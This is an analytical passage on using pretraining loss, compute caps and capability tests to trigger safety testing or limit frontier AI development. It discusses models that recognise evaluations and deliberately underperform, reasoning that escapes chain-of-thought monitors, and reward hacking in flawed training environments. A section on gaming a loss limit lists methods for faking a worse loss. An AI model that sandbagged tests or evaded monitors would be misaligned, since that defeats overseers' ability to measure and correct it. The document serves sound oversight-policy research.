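Nobody has published a comparable experiment in cybersecurity, and the case for loss rests mostly on timing. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, and Pachocki associates advances in cybersecurity with losses below 0.8. Later that year, two AI models solved Zero Energy, the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test is a simulated network in which the designers had not planted a flaw for the attacker to find.

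The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

Loss fell quickly and hacking ability rose quickly in the same year, but developers also expanded reinforcement learning, let agents work for longer and gave them better tools. Any two quantities that change steadily over a year will correlate strongly, whether or not one helps predict the other.

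A better test is whether a model with an unusually low loss for its release date is also unusually good at hacking. GPT-4.5 and o3 would be a useful pair because they came out within a few months of each other, and GPT-4.5 had the lower loss while o3 scored higher on general indexes. If o3 also did better on AISI's cyber tasks, that would count against using loss as a warning of hacking ability.

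Post-training is a particular problem here because hacking exercises suit reinforcement learning. A program can check whether the agent broke in, and developers can generate or buy new exercises. *How to game the METR plot*, a post about METR's time horizons, points out that OpenAI has been explicit about targeting cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering in its Codex coding models. METR had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, most of them from these two fields. Solving two more through post-training would raise the success rate in that range by 14 percentage points without changing the base model's loss.

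The post doesn't claim that developers are training for METR's benchmark, since they have other reasons to want these skills. Even if they were, the gains could be real, because an agent that has practised on thousands of realistic hacking exercises may well be better at real attacks. For a forecaster who relies on loss, a real gain of this kind is worse than a fake one because the danger has grown without warning.

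### What open-weight models could add

AISI also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months.

These lags measure time, so a lag can shrink while the gap in ability grows. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half. If closed models had meanwhile started improving twice as fast, the shorter lag would cover as much progress as 11 months did before, which is more than the earlier eight-month lag covered.

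Open-weight models allow a direct test of loss as a predictor, because anyone with enough hardware can measure the loss of a published base model. A researcher could reuse Ivanov's regression with a cyber score in place of the general index. A large coefficient on loss with a small error would mean that loss adds information beyond release date, but if release date explained most of the variation in scores, it would predict them nearly as well by itself. The largest models are the hardest to include, and the model Ivanov had to leave out, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is one of the two in AISI's comparison.

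### AI research: measuring the work directly

When Kaplan discusses loss, he is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human oversight. To forecast this, it helps to know how much AI already speeds up research, and several people have tried to measure that directly.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so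 outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress also depends on training compute, which AI did not speed up in her model. Better methods must therefore have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally,

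research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then adjusts for good ideas getting harder to find and estimates very roughly ten times. She notes that this is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally.

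Kwa (2026) instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before, a strong assumption for AI-written code. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree.

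Tests of the models themselves show less dramatic results. In METR's November update, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Choosing a research direction probably takes similar judgment, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success takes a long time to confirm.

### What loss adds to the direct measures

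Loss falls when AI researchers find better ways to pretrain models. The speed of the fall is therefore a rough measure of how productive their research has been, which is different from how good the resulting models are at research.

Unlike a staff survey, loss used this way doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity, and a company can measure it for years of old models on the same text. But loss can fall faster for reasons other than help from AI. If OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026 because the company was catching up after two slow years, as gw suggests, the curve would look much the same without any such help.

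Loss could be more useful for explaining changes in a capability index. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's index in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggests that the larger Mythos models brought a substantial jump, after which progress was about 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's central estimate is that the pace doubled. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump combined with a moderate acceleration fits the data quite well.

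Knowing the losses of the models on that graph would help decide between these readings. If a step up in the index came with a sharp fall in loss, a stronger base model probably explains much of it. If the index kept climbing while the loss stayed flat, the gains must have come from post-training or tools. Anthropic knows these losses, so it could add them to the graph.

Loss could also serve as a backup to direct tests. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki warns that developers may not yet be testing for the next important capabilities, and expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. An agent that recognises a dangerous-capability test might deliberately underperform, but a base model has far less opportunity to do so when its loss is measured on ordinary text. A surprisingly low loss combined with a mediocre score on a research test would therefore be a reason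 to investigate further.

### Why rare skills are hard to infer from an average

Rare, high-skill tasks are hard to predict from loss partly because an average over tokens hides performance on small groups of tokens. They would be hard to predict even from an average over skills, because a serious attack or a research project needs several abilities at once, and the weakest can decide the outcome.

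Suppose a project has five stages, all of which must succeed. A model with an 80 percent chance at every stage completes the project 33 percent of the time. Another model has a 95 percent chance at four stages and a 20 percent chance at the fifth. Its average is also 80 percent, but it completes the project only 16 percent of the time. If a developer then trains the second model to 95 percent on its weak stage, its average rises by 15 points and its chance of completing the project rises from 16 to 77 percent.

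Even a strong correlation would leave much uncertainty about any single model. If general loss had a correlation of 0.8 with skill at some kind of attack, we would expect a model whose loss was one standard deviation better than average to be 0.8 standard deviations more skilled than average. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the 95 percent range would run from 0.4 below average to 2.0 above. A correlation this strong would be enough to rank a large group of models roughly, but not to rule out dangerous skill in a particular model.

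Some of the relevant skill may also be missing from any text, because people learn part of laboratory work by practice and never write it down. A model could predict published biology papers very well without being able to guide a beginner through the work, and a test on text would not reveal the gap.

### Testing on text from the hazardous field

One response is to measure loss on text from the field in question, such as specialist biology papers or fixes for security flaws, all newer than the model. This should at least detect whether material from that field was filtered out of the training data. Suppose models with a general loss of 2.0 typically have a loss of 2.3 on the biology papers. If one of them has a loss of 2.6 instead, it probably lacks biology knowledge that models at its level usually have. A forecaster could use this difference alongside the general loss.

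Huang and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since compression was a much better predictor in ordinary subjects when the text matched the benchmark. The perplexity-based version of WMDP-Bio, which is closely related to domain-specific loss, separated filtered from unfiltered models very clearly. However, it compares a model's perplexity on right and wrong answers, which requires an answer key, and doesn't measure the loss on whole documents.

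No published study seems to have tested whether loss on text from a hazardous field predicts hazardous ability across a series of models. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so a first attempt would take fairly little work. Researchers could measure each model's general loss and its loss on biology papers, then see which better predicts its WMDP-Bio score. They could repeat this during fine-tuning to find out whether loss on biology papers falls before the scores rise, as it must to give early warning.

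O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain false information, hoping to make the models harder to misuse. Instead, the models' scores on hazardous knowledge often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the subject's concepts helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Loss on biology papers would be at least as vulnerable to this problem, because a model that has learned the field's vocabulary and style would predict the papers better even if many of its facts were wrong.

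Domain-specific loss would still not reflect what a model gains from practice on hacking exercises after pretraining, or from documents a user supplies later. It might therefore predict capabilities better in biology, where specialist knowledge matters a great deal, than in cyberattack, where much of the recent progress may come from practice.

### Ability and accessible hazard

Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how much danger a released product poses. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The two products have the same loss on any text and the same underlying ability, but someone who wanted help with an attack would find it much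 harder to get from Fable than from Mythos.

Data filtering takes knowledge out of the base model, so it would still have an effect if someone stole the parameters. Safeguards around a product limit what its users can obtain, and a thief could leave them out. Neither has much effect on general loss. Loss on specialist text could reveal the filtering, but only tests of the finished product can show how well the safeguards work. Those tests should include determined attempts to get past them.

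For open-weight models, the harm people can do with a model is much closer to what the model is capable of. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without outside monitoring and fine-tune it, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing protections added after pretraining. The lag of four to seven months that AISI reports is therefore a rough estimate of how long restricted access can keep a given level of hacking ability from becoming widely available.

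## Using loss to trigger tests or to limit development

Held-out loss may be reliable enough to decide when to test a model, even if it is too weak to show what that model can do. How reliable it has to be depends on what a developer must do when a model's loss crosses a set threshold. Halting development requires more reliable evidence than running tests, because an unnecessary halt could hold back a whole industry, while an unnecessary round of tests takes a few weeks of work.

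### Three uses and the cost of mistakes

The mildest use of loss is to trigger dangerous-capability tests. Suppose a developer agrees to run a full set of hacking and biology tests on any agent whose base model has a loss below 0.75. If the agent is harmless, the developer has wasted some staff time and computing power. If a dangerous agent's base model has a loss of 0.77, it won't trigger these tests, but routine tests before release may still catch the danger.

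Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 plan for handling increasingly dangerous models, called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and gave cross-entropy loss as an example of how to track that rise. It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which the compute trigger would miss.

A threshold that requires safeguards is more demanding. A developer whose model fell below a certain loss would have to add protections, such as stronger defences against theft or filters on biology questions, even if no test had found a danger. After a false alarm, filters would block students and vaccine researchers, and the product would come out later than its rivals. A missed danger would leave a hazardous model on sale or poorly guarded.

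The most demanding use of loss is to limit development, with companies stopping training of stronger models until they meet an agreed condition. A false alarm could delay useful science and medicine for months or years, and would probably help any developer that hadn't agreed to the limit. A limit that misses a danger could be worse than no limit, because companies and regulators may relax their other precautions while models stay within it.

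For all of these uses, a loss threshold will tend to miss dangers more often than it raises false alarms, and misses usually do more harm. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, so the tests it triggers will seldom be wasted. But a model with a high loss may still be strong, because post-training may have added a great deal. Developers can partly correct for this by setting the threshold early.

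### How prediction error sets the margin

How early depends on the size of the prediction error. Suppose a forecaster expects a certain hacking skill to appear when base models reach a loss of 0.70 on a shared test text, and that the errors of such forecasts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The probability that a model with loss x has the skill is then

P(x) = Φ((0.70 − x) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let M be the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that acting in time prevents the harm entirely. Acting is worthwhile if P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means

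P > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed danger does 1,000 units of harm in every case, while a false alarm does 1 unit if it leads to tests, 30 if it leads to safeguards and 500 if it leads to a halt.

| Action | Act when the chance of danger reaches | Loss at which to act, s = 0.01 | Loss at which to act, s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start tests | 0.1% | 0.731 | 0.793 |
| Add safeguards | 2.9% | 0.719 | 0.757 |
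| Halt development | 33% | 0.704 | 0.713 |

With the larger error, the developer should start testing at a loss of 0.793, long before it expects the skill to appear. Testing that early costs little. But the developer would not halt development until the loss reached 0.713, when there is already a one-in-three chance that its model has the skill.

A regulator might want that chance to be no more than 1 percent. The limit would then have to be 0.70 + 2.33 × 0.03 = 0.770, and developers would give up a 0.07 reduction in loss that was probably safe. That is as large as the gap between the loss Pachocki associates with open mathematics problems and the middle of his next window. If the error were 0.01, the limit could be 0.723. A forecaster with a large error can therefore still run a sensible testing programme, but can't set a safe limit without blocking a lot of development that is probably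 safe.

Anthropic's recent models give a rough idea of how large the error might be. From June to November 2026, their scores on a general index were typically 1.6 points from a line with a slope of 5.6 points per 0.01 of loss, equivalent to an error of about 0.003 on Anthropic's loss scale. But the three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 were spread over 10.5 points, equivalent to 0.019. The error can evidently be several times larger when post-training changes. A general index is also easier to predict than a single hacking skill.

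Better post-training also raises the loss at which the skill appears, a one-way shift that the bell curve leaves out. If that loss rose by 0.02 a year, the safeguards margin of 0.019 in the table would disappear within a year. A loss threshold would need regular revision to stay as cautious as it was at the start.

### Pachocki's common limits

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes that developers commit to a first limit on development, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Later limits would follow in the same way.

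Pachocki thinks that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression, so another large drop in loss will probably bring some. This is the strongest argument for using loss to trigger tests or limit development, and it holds even if no one knows which capability will appear at a loss of 0.69. Developers can't test for a capability they haven't thought of, and Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to work less well over the same period as models get better at recognising tests and training.

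OpenAI has some evidence for that last step. According to 机器之心, it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. That leaves less for a monitor to read. A company that kept lowering loss would be adding abilities it couldn't name while losing its best way to notice them. This is a reason to stop and improve the monitoring, even if loss doesn't predict any particular skill.

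On this argument, loss has to predict how well people can monitor a model, which may be easier than predicting its skill at cyberattacks. Held-out loss measures what a network can work out without writing anything down, and this same ability makes its reasoning hard to monitor. Nobody has published a curve relating held-out loss to monitorability across many models, but OpenAI could produce one with the models it already has.

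Loss is useful for limiting development for the same reasons it is attractive for forecasting, such as its early availability. It also means the same thing whether people or AI systems did the research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, calls loss a natural metric to build limits around in many possible schemes for slowing development.

The condition for lifting the limit is the least developed part of the proposal. Somebody has to decide whether a new monitor works. The safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, the limit would either become permanent or last until companies under commercial pressure declared the milestone met.

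A limit on loss would also slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov calculates from his open-weight estimate that such a limit could at most halve the pace, and adds that this might be the right amount of slowing.

### Why Kaplan doubts a limit on loss alone

Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and welcomes OpenAI's data. His first objection is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

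He also expects that if a limit stops developers from improving their base models, they will apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper ones. They might even add ordinary next-token training to that later stage, where the limit doesn't apply.

Kaplan thinks this could be the riskier approach. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks that a model practises and is scored on. If one environment has a scoring flaw, intense training will strengthen whatever behaviour exploits it, and the model may learn to pursue high scores in general. 机器之心 reports that faulty environments contributed to some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents.

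Kaplan gives the results of an automated audit of four Claude models as evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. The four models went through post-training in the same batch. Lower audit scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

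He would expect this order, but he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. The table also compares different base models after similar post-training. To show that heavier reinforcement learning makes models less safe, Anthropic would have to vary the amount applied to a single base model.

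Pachocki's proposal addresses the opposite risk, that stronger base models do more of their reasoning out of sight. Kaplan concedes there are signs of this. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can also become stronger, and on balance he considers it more dangerous to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Neither company has published an experiment comparing the two risks, so this is still largely a matter of judgment.

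### How to game a limit on loss

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. Ivanov's example of a model that never outputs the letter Z shows how large the effect can be. A developer could use the idea like this:

1. It trains a base model in the normal way. The model has a loss of 0.69, and the limit is 0.75.
2. It adds a filter that gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and scales up the other probabilities so that they still add up to one.
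3. An evaluator tests the model on a file that contains the word "size". The surprisal of that token is −ln 0, which is infinite.
4. A single infinite term makes the average infinite, however well the model predicted everything else. On paper, it is now the worst predictor possible.
5. The developer removes the filter and starts reinforcement learning on the original model.

No auditor would accept an infinite loss, but a weaker filter can produce a believable one. If one token in 200 contains a Z, and the filter divides the probability of each such token by e²⁰ (about 500 million), the average loss rises by about 20/200 = 0.1, so the model appears to have a loss of 0.79 and passes.

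Another method spreads the damage evenly. The developer blends the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over all V tokens in its vocabulary:

p′ = 0.9p + 0.1/V

The most probable token stays the same, but the loss rises by about −ln 0.9, or 0.105.

An auditor could detect the Z filter by listing the tokens with the highest surprisal, and could undo the blend by adjusting the probabilities before scoring. Kaplan's own examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are harder to police because each could be an honest research choice. One involves the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it near the end of pretraining, and the loss drops as the parameters settle. A developer could delay part of that reduction until after the official measurement.

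It could also add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. Or it could let the format of its training text drift from that of the test text. According to Kaplan, none of these changes needs to weaken the finished agent.

The market provides no opposing incentive, because neither customers nor a company's own staff reward low loss. Kaplan argues that a developer who wanted to look weaker on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. That is mostly right, but an index score also depends on the tools and the number of tokens an agent may use. A developer could lower its score by testing in a poor setup, unless an outsider chose the setup.

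Davidmanheim is less worried, because he thinks the perplexity of a pretraining run is harder to game than most other plausible metrics. He accepts, though, that someone could trivially sabotage it on a given dataset. Keeping the test text secret would make such sabotage harder, but it wouldn't help against a delayed learning-rate schedule, which raises the loss on every text.

How much gaming matters also depends on what the loss is used for. A developer that hides a low loss to avoid a limit on development may gain months of progress over its rivals. It has little to gain from hiding the loss if the only consequence is a round of tests, and may even want to advertise it.

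### A set of measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other things alongside it:

- the finished model's general ability, on an index such as the ECI
- its ability to evade monitoring, in dedicated internal tests
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people are still involved in the work

The index and the monitoring tests each cover a gap in the loss figure. The index reflects reinforcement learning, and the tests directly address Pachocki's main concern. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how the company divides its computing power among activities.

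The disadvantage is that nobody can know a finished model's index score until the model exists, and by then a company can use it for research and a thief can steal it. Kaplan therefore supports a cooling-off period, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a set number of days, to leave time for safety tests, before using it for research on AI capabilities. Amodei has also announced that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

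A set of measures needs a rule for combining them, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose four measures have independent errors, and each detects a real danger 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

| Rule | Dangers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any measure crosses its line | 99.8% | 19% |
| Act only if all four do | 41% | Under 0.001% |

The first rule suits a decision to run more tests, where a false alarm in five is tolerable. For a decision to halt development, companies would probably push for a rule closer to the second, which would miss most of the dangers. In practice, one new training method could mislead several measures at once, so the errors would not be independent and the first rule would detect fewer dangers than calculated.

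### Capping research compute

Stein-Perlman would rather limit the computing power that companies use for research than limit perplexity. He regards perplexity as easy to game and notes that a limit on it would not restrict post-training. More fundamentally, he objects to any limit on how capable a model may be, because researchers would keep discovering better methods while it was in force. If a rival country stole those methods, it could immediately train a much stronger model, and the slowdown would probably end.

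*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a cap on research compute could work. A company logs every job on its chips, including the hours, chip type, owner and code or data involved. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, such as serving customers or safety work. About every two weeks, it publishes the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as harmless. An outside auditor checks the result.

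In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a cap and 20 percent with one. The company doesn't have to switch anything off, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers. In a blog version of the proposal with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up something more durable.

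The weak point is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that no definition can perfectly track whether a piece of work will improve capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research through. That choice makes sense when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, but it would also restrict some safety research.

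A compute cap needs a margin for error, just as a loss threshold does. Dean and Larsen believe strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to evade the audits. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

Davidmanheim and Stein-Perlman disagree about how easy loss is to manipulate, but they agree that a limit on pretraining alone, such as a limit on loss, is fundamentally insufficient. Davidmanheim would start with a full stop to all training until there are agreed rules. Stein-Perlman's second choice, a delay before companies deploy new models, partly overlaps with Anthropic's cooling-off period, which is a delay of this kind for internal research.

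### Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have so far based their thresholds on the compute used to train a single model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced models, set the threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds trigger duties, such as assessing risks or publishing safety information, but don't limit development.

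A compute threshold is easy to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. California's definition also counts the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a loss figure leaves out. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency tripled annually, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then be far below the American threshold and just above the European one, though it would be just as capable.

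Anthropic's figures suggest that this is already happening. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's post and Sam McCandlish both say most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations, and that McCandlish's total includes post-training. In the passages 机器之心 summarizes, Kaplan says he thinks even a developer that put no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one training run, though it would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

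The statement covers only "most" models, though, and may leave out the most dangerous ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that it is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. If he is right, the American threshold still covers the strongest models, but a repeat of Fable 5 would now be right at the threshold.

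Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵. That would restore some margin for perhaps two years at the rate of improvement assumed above. A loss threshold wouldn't need this particular correction, because better pretraining methods lower the loss. It would still become outdated as post-training improves, though any kind of improvement makes a compute threshold outdated. Lawmakers could use both thresholds and apply the duties to any model that crosses either one.

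### Thresholds on direct tests

The leading companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on tests of dangerous skills. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level.

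Capability tests are a much better basis than loss for deciding on safeguards. A hacking test measures hacking directly, and its result reflects everything the developer did after pretraining. But a model that fails a test may still have the skill, because the testers may not have brought it out. Apollo Research's forecasts for software repair put an optimized agent 33 percentage points above a basic one in the same month. If a hacking test had the same gap and the danger began when an optimized agent scored 60 percent, a developer that tested only a basic agent would have to act when that agent scored 27 percent.

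A margin can allow for poor elicitation, since testers can estimate how much scores would rise with better tools and prompts. But a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose could score anything down to zero, so a margin can't allow for that. A framework could therefore use loss as a backup, requiring more thorough elicitation whenever an agent scores much worse than its base model's loss would suggest.

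Thorough elicitation for every hazardous skill is too expensive to repeat for each of the many versions a model goes through in training. Developers could instead measure loss continuously and run the full set of tests when it has fallen by an agreed amount, or by a fixed date at the latest, in case post-training improves while the loss stays flat.

### Who could verify a loss figure

Outsiders can measure the loss of an open-weight model if the developer has released the base version, and Ivanov measured it for 19 such models. They can't do this for the leading closed models, because companies keep the base model private and sell the finished agent, whose probabilities for arbitrary text mean little. To measure the loss of a closed model, an auditor would have to work inside the company or have special access to its systems.

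How much access depends on which kind of cheating the auditor has to rule out:

| What the auditor needs | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| To run the base model on new text of the auditor's choice | A false figure, or a test text that leaked |
| The parameters of both the base model and the finished agent | A weak model submitted in place of the real one |
| The training code, settings and records | A delayed learning-rate schedule or an unusual objective |
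| A log of all large computing jobs | A stronger model that the company never declared |

An auditor could compare the parameters to tell whether the agent came from the base model under test, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of them close to their original values. To check for a delayed learning-rate schedule, the auditor could train the model a little further on ordinary text while lowering the learning rate, then measure its loss again. A large drop would mean the first measurement was too high. This check is a kind of elicitation for loss, and it requires computing power and skilled staff.

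The log of computing jobs is much the same record that Dean and Larsen want for their compute cap. Without it, an auditor could confirm the loss of every model the company presents and still miss a model that breaks the limit but was never presented. So a limit on loss wouldn't be much simpler to verify than a cap on compute.

Independent evaluators may soon have this kind of access. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, and the evaluators would be able to test the companies' unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among Amodei's principles for legislation.

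Embedded evaluators would also ease the worry about trade secrets. Pachocki says publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. To enforce a limit, an evaluator would only have to certify that a model's loss is above the agreed value, and the exact figure could stay private. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies report compute through a channel that punishes false statements, such as financial disclosures, and the same would make sense for loss.

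Using loss to trigger tests could work with much less verification than using it to limit development. A company could report its own loss on a shared text, and an evaluator could repeat the measurement on a few randomly chosen models. If the reported loss were slightly wrong, the tests would start a little late, but setting the trigger with a generous margin could allow for that delay.
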